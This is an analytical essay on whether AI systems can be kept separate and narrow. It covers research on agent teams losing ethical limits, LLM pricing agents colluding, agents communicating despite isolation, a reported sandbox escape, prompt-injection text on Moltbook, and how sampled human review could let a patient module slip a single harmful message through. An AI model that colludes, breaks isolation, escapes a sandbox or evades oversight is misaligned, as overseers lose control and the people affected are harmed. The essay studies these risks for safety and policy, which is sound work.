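Dividing a task can also change which risks a system takes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks, such as increasing a bank's profits without discriminating against borrowers. In the main experiment, teams did better on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, measured on a seven-point scale based on the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow.

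Part of the difference arose because, when one agent on a team refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing that agent and carried on. But when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. They think the main reason is that agents concentrated on their own part of the job and lost sight of ethical limits on the job as a whole.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at why this happens. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The test group had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to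 meet the first target. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which made the average cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a stronger model does not reliably make a team safer or more dangerous, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

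Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program and to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The explanation worked less well on the news task, where only one model showed a consistent link.

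Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The best solution combined written safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except one, which recovered only partly.

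These experiments used only Anthropic's models, and they measured how agents balanced two goals, not whether people could stop them. Still, they show that narrow roles, which are meant to make each agent easier to check, can leave nobody responsible for what the agents do together. An agent that can see the whole project and has the power to change it is very close to the powerful orchestrator that Hyland and colleagues wanted to avoid. A person could take on that responsibility instead, if she followed the whole project and could send work back.

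Someone with bad intentions can also cause harm by combining models that are each harmless on their own.

### Separate agents with a shared resource

The members of those teams shared a task, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person and drew on the same limited resource. It compared them with a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios.

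In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in larger groups never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Adding a leader helped at every size, and groups of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent when their leader was told to rank jobs by value.

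Preventing agents from messaging one another did less harm when they had another way to share information. In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and could all read the same patient notes. With Opus 5, agents that could not message one another succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could. Clearer instructions about when to book a patient raised the messaging agents' success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The difference between one agent and many therefore depends heavily on how people organise the work.

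A third setting shows what can go wrong when agents read messages too late. Groups of agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The request almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent had read it before completing the order only about half to two-thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

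A human relay would delay every message, so it would probably need a similar rule to stop a module from taking an important action while a message to it is waiting for approval. The rule would slow the system further, but without it, the delay from human review could cause a module to make a mistake that the waiting message would have prevented.

### Coordination without messages

*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) is the classic experiment on coordination without messages. It put simple pricing programs in a simulated market, where each program could see past prices and learned by trial and error which price earned it the most. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually rose again.

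Prices can stay high without any agreement because a seller that undercuts a rival can earn less overall if the rival retaliates. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a week at the high price and $6 at the competitive one. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 in the first week, but if prices then stay low for two weeks, it earns $27 over the three weeks instead of $30. A program that learns from its profits can learn to avoid undercutting without any concept of a cartel.

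*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the earlier programs often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models can start with written instructions and no training in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude, partly because of concern about starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves.

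These agents became better at making money together without becoming more general, since they could still only set prices. But collusion is a problem for separation, because agents can collude without sending any messages that a relay could stop.

Similar behaviour can also make a group worse at its job. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, and they could complete all eight available jobs only if some agents chose each service. When all nine saw the same number in their instructions, they often made the same choice, and none of the 24 groups completed every job. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups did. Both cases used the same set of numbers and differed only in which agents saw which. Separate copies of a model may therefore need different information to behave like separate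 agents.

Collusion is harder to prevent because small differences in information or wording can also affect prices unexpectedly. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. A company could therefore unintentionally cause its agent to collude, and a regulator reading the instructions might not notice anything wrong.

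## What deployed systems show about separation

Outside experiments, companies and their customers decide how to connect AI systems, and the most capable systems they use are neither narrow nor separate.

### Specialists and general models

A few years ago there were good reasons to expect AI to become a collection of specialists. Early versions of ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves, but a program that passed the moves to the chess engine Stockfish could beat any human. If specialists stayed better and cheaper, the first system to resemble AGI would probably be a manager that gave each task to the right specialist. Drexler's services model relied on a similar expectation. Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England, repeated the forecast for financial regulators in *The gathering swarm* in August 2025. He thought general intelligence might emerge from interacting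 agents "each specialised in narrow tasks", without anyone designing the whole.

His examples included ant colonies and AutoGPT, an early program that used a language model to carry out long tasks. He accepted that none of them had the agency that general intelligence requires. AutoGPT also fits the forecast poorly because it ran on a general model, GPT-4, which it called repeatedly for different jobs.

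The strongest systems of 2026 are general models. Their developers trained each model on material from chemistry, law and programming together, rather than assembling it from a separate module for each field.

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues argued for the patchwork hypothesis partly by citing the limits of single models. They wrote that no individual model had "come close" to the full range of human abilities, and that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

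The three-hour figure was soon out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The second estimate is very uncertain because the test contains few tasks that long, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) is well above three hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

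The remark that no model had come close is harder to assess, but it also looks dated now. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Models still fall short on more ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

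Such gaps could be a reason to combine systems, but only if the systems have different gaps. If a model is bad at judging which result matters, a second copy of it will probably be bad at that too.

The modular forecast was partly right, since general models now routinely hand work to specialised programs. But the general model directing the work is often the most capable part of the system. This weakens the hope that a simple manager could direct clever but limited specialists, so that no part of the system would understand the whole.

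### Teams made from one model

General models also work in teams. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked on the same code "without active human intervention". After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system.

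*Claude Code Swarms* (2026), published the same month, explains that customers can do something similar by changing a setting in Anthropic's programming tool. A lead agent can then delegate to several other agents, which coordinate with one another as they work. For these users, connecting agents takes less effort than keeping a person between them.

Anthropic has since run much larger teams on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean so that a computer could check every step. People had expected this to take years, but Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished in 11 days. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them, and his only mathematical guidance was occasional instructions about what to do first. Kevin Buzzard, who had started a human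 project with the same goal, congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones. An agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, so it did not need to understand the state of the whole project.

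*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One agent led and 999 helped. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction from people during the run | Occasional instructions from one researcher | None |
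| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text produced by the model | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The comparison favors the second team, which used a newer model and had a head start. Anthropic gave it 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved, along with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself.

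All 1,000 agents ran the same general model, and the lead differed from the helpers only in its instructions. The project is therefore good evidence that general systems can combine their work on a large scale, but, like the controlled experiments on teams, it provides little evidence about narrow modules.

Anthropic put barriers around the team of agents but let the agents share information with one another. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and all its traffic went through a gateway. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Barriers between agents can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another in July 2026 although they were supposed to be isolated.

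People could not have relayed messages between agents fast enough to keep up with the second Fermat team. It used two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 70 million an hour. Most of that was probably reasoning and Lean code, but suppose 1% was messages to other agents. At three-quarters of a word per token, 35 people would have had to read 250 words a minute without a break, with no time to think about what they read.

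Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well because Lean checks the finished proof, so people can trust the result without following how the agents reached it. If 1,000 agents wrote a plan for reorganising a hospital, no program could confirm that the plan was good. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the proof, so it wouldn't detect anything else the agents had done.

Current models seem to work best in teams with a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a well-defined request and response. They do worse as long-lived peers with different goals and nobody in charge. This may change, but for now the most productive teams are likely to have an orchestrator, which gives overseers an obvious place to monitor the system.

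### Shared protocols and personal agents

Before common standards, programmers often had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application and a tool. Ten applications and 20 tools could need 200 connections. If every application and tool follows the same standard, each needs only one adapter, for a total of 30.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A tool's provider describes what the tool does and what input it needs. The application passes that description to the model, which can then write a request in the right form. The application sends the request to the tool and returns the result to the model.

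With Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, an operator publishes a card describing an agent's skills, and other agents can use the card to find that agent, send it a task and receive the result. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that A2A lets agents coordinate without a person in between, and that developers increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to one another as well as to tools. Businesses, programmers and researchers already use such systems.

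MCP's descriptions of permitted inputs resemble the typed interfaces that Hyland and colleagues recommend. But MCP allows free-text inputs, so following the standard does not by itself limit what passes through. Standards could also help people who want more separation, because messages in the same format are easier to log or hold. A company could add a human relay to an A2A connection if it accepted the delay.

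Personal agents, which act for an individual through accounts such as email, a calendar or an online shop, can also connect separate systems. A customer who gives one agent access to both a bank account and an email account has linked the two companies' systems, even if the companies never agreed to link them. No developer or regulator has to approve that combination, and the companies may not know about it.

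OpenClaw is a program for running such agents. Its agents wake at regular intervals, look for something to do, and go dormant again. Their owners shape them through text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files that set an agent's personality, its routine and what it remembers between sessions.

An agent that answers email has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages. Hyland and colleagues would not allow a single agent to do all three. The owner could split the work between two agents and approve what passes between them, but many people want an assistant so that they can stop reading their email.

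### What people learned from Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only these agents were supposed to post, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and some appeared to found a religion about crustaceans, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

People were much more involved in this than it seemed. Li reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent.

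Li tried to measure how many agents acted on their own, using the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should post erratically. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

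By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had attracted attention, including the religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. A 44-hour outage provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were watching closely.

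These percentages are less informative than they look because only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted often enough to classify. More importantly, regular timing suggests that software decided when to post, but it doesn't show who decided what to say. An agent whose owner had told it what to post every four hours would count as autonomous. *When Agents Talk* concludes that Moltbook's agents were not fully autonomous, because people wrote the files that defined their beliefs and behaviour, though some owners gave them much more freedom than others did.

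Researchers disagree about how to treat the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and describes a society with no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says that public records alone cannot show how much of the activity came from the agents and how much from people prompting them. The second position seems right, given what Wiz and 404 Media found.

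On Moltbook, agents belonging to thousands of strangers read and answered one another's posts, and nobody had to approve the messages first. Connecting an agent to the others therefore also exposed it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Li cites an analysis that found text designed to hijack agents in 2.6% of the site's content. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, quotes Suleyman as saying of Moltbook, "No matter how autonomous it was, in hindsight, it doesn't really matter." The degree of autonomy matters a great deal if the site is cited as evidence that agents spontaneously turn against people, but it matters less to the question of separation.

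The agents showed little sign of becoming more capable together. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation, and agents rarely returned one another's attention. Moltbook had far more agents than the Fermat team, but they had no common task, no leader and no shared record of what remained to be done. Many connections are evidently not enough to create a patchwork AGI. Meta still bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

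### Specialists that have stayed specialised

AlphaFold transformed the study of proteins, and several years later it is still a narrow system that only predicts molecular structures. In 2024, Google DeepMind broadened it to predict how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules. Biologists want accurate structures from it, and teaching it unrelated skills, such as writing contracts, would not make the structures more accurate.

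The task also has a natural boundary. Its inputs and outputs have a fixed form, and laboratories have produced many known structures to learn from. Few jobs are like this. A legal assistant, for example, may need to know medicine for one case and engineering for the next, so its users will keep wanting it to know more.

A narrow program can also become part of a broader system without changing. A general agent could read the literature on a disease, choose a protein to investigate, run AlphaFold and plan a laboratory experiment. AlphaFold would be as limited as before, but a safety case based on its limits would not cover the agent that used it.

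### A human check that loosens with experience

Developers can also keep a system's job narrow by restricting what it may do, however much the underlying model knows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians supervise the AI in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

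The first stage works like a human relay, since nothing reaches the patient until a person agrees. In the second, a physician still reviews every decision but may do so too late to prevent a mistake. In the third, most prescriptions reach patients without a physician seeing them. This loosening is planned, and the early checks are meant to show whether the later ones can be lighter.

If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, they could be equally confident that it was below 0.6%. This assumes that they would notice every serious error, that later patients resembled earlier ones, and that the system stayed the same, since one version's record is weaker evidence about an update. An error rate somewhere below 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely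 do lasting damage, but it would be far too high for a system whose errors could kill thousands of people.

Checking weekly samples is a good way to find faults that recur. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 50 at random. If 1% were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong prescription about 40% of the time, and four weeks of samples would include at least one about 87% of the time. But a single bad prescription would have only a 5% chance of being in that week's sample.

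This difference matters for any relay run the same way. After readers had approved thousands of harmless messages, managers would have a good argument for checking only a sample. Sampling might be enough if the modules made only honest, repeated mistakes. But the main worry about a superintelligence, which there is no particular reason to have about an acne service, is that a module could be waiting for a chance to send a single harmful message. Sampling would then remove most of the protection just as the module had earned people's trust.

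Utah supplements physician review with a time limit and legal liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch, though the parties may extend it. It relaxes particular rules for the company and states that this is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws it has not waived, so the company has a reason to be careful even once physicians see only a sample. Liability can partly substitute for human review when a patient can recover and a court can award damages, but it cannot compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control.

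### The limits of a good record

Companies deploy what they expect to be profitable, so the spread of connected general agents is mainly evidence about what customers want. It does not show that separate modules could not do the same work. A company that never tries a strict human relay will not find out whether it is cheaper than expected or fails in some unexpected way.

Companies also choose which results to publicise. Martin mentions that more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran short of memory, storage or processing power, but outsiders cannot count the failed projects that were never announced. Successful teams are therefore better evidence of what agents can sometimes do than of how often they do it.

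The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about stronger systems, because an AI that is unable to seize power will have a perfect record even if it would seize power given the chance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate evidence about existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, whether the prediction is safety or extinction. Someone who predicts extinction has to give evidence for each step leading to it, and a failure in today's systems supports only one of those steps. They also warn that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use enough of them or connect them to important decisions, so a good record in small trials may not last even if the systems get no smarter.

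Past experience would be more useful if people could tell when a new system had moved beyond it, but that is becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator cannot tell from an estimate that runs from 5.3 to 66 hours whether the next model is slightly stronger than the last or several times stronger.

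## What separation costs and who would pay it

Companies connect AI systems because connected systems get more done. Keeping systems apart, or putting people between them, means giving up some of that work. Whether a rule requiring separation can last will depend largely on how much work is lost and who loses it.

### The speed limit set by human steps

Time is the easiest part of the loss to calculate. In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split among them, so the rest limits the total gain. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a job that people share with AI. If people must still do the work that took a fraction h of the original time, and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k) times faster.

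Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and people must still do five hours of the work. An AI that is 100 times faster does the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes. The project now takes just under six hours, so it is about 17 times faster. No AI could make it more than 20 times faster, because people would still need five hours for their part.

| Share of time that stays human | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
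|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even if a project runs 17 times faster with AI, a competitor that removed the human steps would be about six times faster still. That advantage equals 1 + h(k − 1), where h is the share of the time kept human and k is the AI's speed relative to people, so it grows as AI gets faster. With 5% of the time kept human, the competitor is only 1.45 times faster if AI is 10 times faster than people, but 51 times faster if AI is 1,000 times faster. A company could therefore adopt human checks that put it at little disadvantage, then fall far behind a few years later without having changed them.

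A human relay also creates work that nobody did before. If reading the modules' messages took another five hours, the project would take almost 11 hours in total and would be only nine times faster than it used to be.

Hiring more readers can help a company that has many separate projects, since each reader can follow a different one. A firm that processes invoices, for example, would pay for separation mainly in wages. The ten-module relay described earlier would need about 50 employees, who would cost about $3 million a year at $60,000 each. Hiring helps less with a single project in which each step depends on the one before.

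Human steps add the least delay, proportionally, when the work also has to wait for something else. A drug might need 300 days of planning and analysis and 700 days of trials in patients. If AI did the planning and analysis 100 times faster, the project would take 703 days. If humans still did 50 days of that work, it would take about 753 days, only 7% longer. But a software project with the same 300 days of work and no trials would take three days without the human steps and more than 52 with them. Separation would therefore slow much of medicine relatively little, but it would greatly slow software, mathematics and a good deal of AI research.

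### Ideas that need several fields at once

The separated system might never produce the same result, although Amdahl's law assumes that it eventually does. Charles Darwin found an important part of his theory of natural selection while reading Thomas Malthus on human population. A biology module would have had no particular reason to query an economics module about Malthus, and the economics module would have lacked the biology needed to connect his argument to animals. People can pass questions and answers between modules, but only after someone has thought of the question.

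There are too many possible questions to try them all. If each of ten modules knows 1,000 ideas, there are 45 million ways to pair an idea from one module with an idea from another. At one pair per message, a relay handling 900 messages an hour would need almost six years to send them all. A good researcher would ignore nearly all of these pairs as useless, but recognising which ones to ignore often takes some knowledge of both fields.

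One module could instead send all its information to another. To use it, the second module would have to learn the first one's subject, so it would no longer be narrow. For discoveries of this kind, the exchange that makes a group of modules more useful also makes it more general, so no arrangement of messages would fully avoid this tradeoff.

Scientists who know two fields could make some of these connections themselves. Nobody has measured how many they would miss. The experiment to test whether narrow models can combine into a general system would also help measure this, because researchers could compare the group's discoveries with those of a general model trained on all the same material.

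### How much tools could supply

Drexler argued that separate services could do everything people might want from an AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the slightly weaker claim that Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He points out that AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4, and that the world already has physicists and biologists, who mainly need better tools. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-generation language models could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if developers never trained larger ones.

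Webb's estimate suggests, plausibly, that people had barely begun to use the models they had, but it does not show that stronger models add little. Aguirre also acknowledges that some apparently narrow jobs need broad knowledge. Self-driving cars, for example, took so long partly because a safe driver has to understand much more than roads. He suggests spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on one field to get a superhuman specialist with near-human general abilities, which might be an excellent product but would not be a narrow system.

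The essayist Gwern Branwen gives the best-known case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He considers AI that only analyses and predicts, with people approving and carrying out every action. He argues that AI agents would beat such tools for two reasons:

- Agents act without waiting for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage.
- Agents also learn better. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop, so its analysis improves too.

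Later language models support the claim about learning better than early ones, which seemed to count against it because they acquired most of their abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but o3 scored much higher on an index of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what works.

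This supports the claim that practice at acting makes a system more capable. But it does not mean that people have to let the system act after training. A company can train a model by reinforcement learning and then let it only answer questions, which would keep much of the improvement but lose the speed.

Customers might not be content for long with a tool that only gives advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal should make good use of every available resource, including the planning tool itself. Someone who asked how to run a warehouse more cheaply might well get a plan that put the AI in charge of the warehouse. They could still refuse, but they would be rejecting what looked like the best advice.

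Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI reaches a similar conclusion to Gwern's. He expects strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation, partly because many tasks benefit from both. He adds that training such systems may be the easiest way to get good performance, and that planning may also emerge without being intended as systems become more sophisticated. He put the chance of strong incentives at 80% if building such systems becomes possible and affordable.

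The two sides are discussing slightly different restrictions. Drexler would let AI services act as long as each task is bounded, and Aguirre would let a narrow system act on its own. Gwern's argument about speed therefore applies most strongly to a human relay, which has a person at every step, and much less to a delivery robot that never needs to ask a person. His argument about learning is a problem for all of these proposals if the best way to make a specialist is to start with a general agent.

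### Who would bear the loss

Patients could lose the most from separation. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better than rushing, because almost everyone can enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If separation delayed by five years a treatment that would prevent half of those deaths, 25 million more people would die, about 0.3% of the world's population. If we count only people alive now and treat every death alike, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could easily believe that it would, but a reduction that large is impossible if the risk is only one in 10,000.

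Part of the cost would be a transfer, since the $3 million the employer pays the relay readers would be their income. Aguirre cites economic modelling in which wages rise with productivity as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse when it can replace workers entirely. If that is right, rules that keep people necessary would benefit many workers at the expense of AI companies' owners and of customers who want lower prices.

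### Why restraint leaks away

A company that separates its systems pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it. Its customers can also switch to a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues raise this problem for the controlled agent markets they propose, because safer agents that have to stop for checks will be slower, and so less competitive, than agents that don't.

A related problem is leakage, in which strict rules in one place move the activity elsewhere instead of ending it. If a safe market for agents is slow and expensive, users have a reason to switch to an open one. A company can also move abroad, and Aguirre says that developers can generally evade a local prohibition by relocating. Even a single worker can cause leakage if she gets tired of waiting for a relay and copies one module's answer into another herself.

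The cautious company may then have made things worse, because the work goes to people who take fewer precautions and the company has less money and influence to change the rules. This is a common argument against acting alone, but it also suits companies that would rather not act at all.

Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for a while. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Pauses of a few weeks show that companies can stop when they are worried enough. But a rule requiring separation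 would have to last for years, including long periods without incidents, and it would probably need outside enforcement.

### Limits on computation

Training and running large models take a great many arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Aguirre proposes that governments prohibit any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including training, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP a second. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second.

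He thinks governments could enforce this because the necessary chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. For example, only one firm builds the machines that print circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. Manufacturers could design the chips to stop working unless their owner kept renewing a licence, or to connect only to other chips on an approved list.

A cap on each training run would miss a group of small systems, but Aguirre's counting rule is broader. It counts every computation that could have changed the output, including the training of every network that contributed. If 20 separately trained modules took 10^26 FLOP each, their joint answer would count as 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That would exceed the limit of 10^27, although each module used only a tenth of it.

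The count stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. A relay reader who rewrote each message in her own words might reset the count, while one who approved messages unchanged would not. This rule suits a relay fairly well, since rewriting also removes anything hidden in the wording. But a lot of money would depend on what counts as "significant", so companies would have a reason to call light editing a significant change.

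The rule is much weaker for a group of copies of one model, because the copies share the same training. The limit on speed doesn't help much either. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November wrote about 19,000 tokens a second. If each token took 10^12 FLOP, a plausible figure for a large model, they ran at about 2 × 10^16 FLOP a second, which is 1/5,000 of the proposed limit and 1/50 of the level at which a company would have to report. Reading their notes would have added to that rate, but probably not enough to reach the limit.

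An approved list of connections would not stop such a group, because agents that exchange text do not need fast links between chips. The Fermat team wrote about 80 kilobytes of text a second in total, which is less data than an ordinary video call uses.

Aguirre wants each output to eventually carry a certified total of the computation used to produce it. This could reveal when systems from different companies are combined, because a module that receives an output could add the sender's total to its own. But if a person copied the text from one system to another without the certificate, nobody would know that the two had worked together.

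Computation is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, what takes 10^27 FLOP now would take 10^26 in two and a half years. He accepts that a fixed limit would soon stop being useful if the most capable systems improved this quickly, and he would let an international agency lower it.

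Anthropic has since given evidence that this is a serious problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He wants regulators to consider models' abilities and how much AI is accelerating research. He also supports lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

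backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous, or may be already. A reply there points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's very strongest may have used more. Even so, a limit of 10^27 would have left most of the year's Claude models untouched, and modules made with the same efficient methods would be easier still to keep below it.

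### Strict liability

Under ordinary liability, someone who is harmed usually has to show that the company was at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, as owners of wild animals often must. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Liability would also be "joint and several", meaning a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide it among themselves.

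If companies had to pay for the damage they cause, some safeguards would pay for themselves. Suppose a relay costs $100 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents $450 million of expected damage a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would want the relay. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, the relay would save it only $45 million a year, and going without it would make more financial sense. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem for accidents that insurers can cover, but no insurer can cover human extinction.

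Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence and let judges halt dangerous activities before they cause harm. He favours liability mainly because legislators could introduce it faster than full regulation, but says it is not ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale risks.

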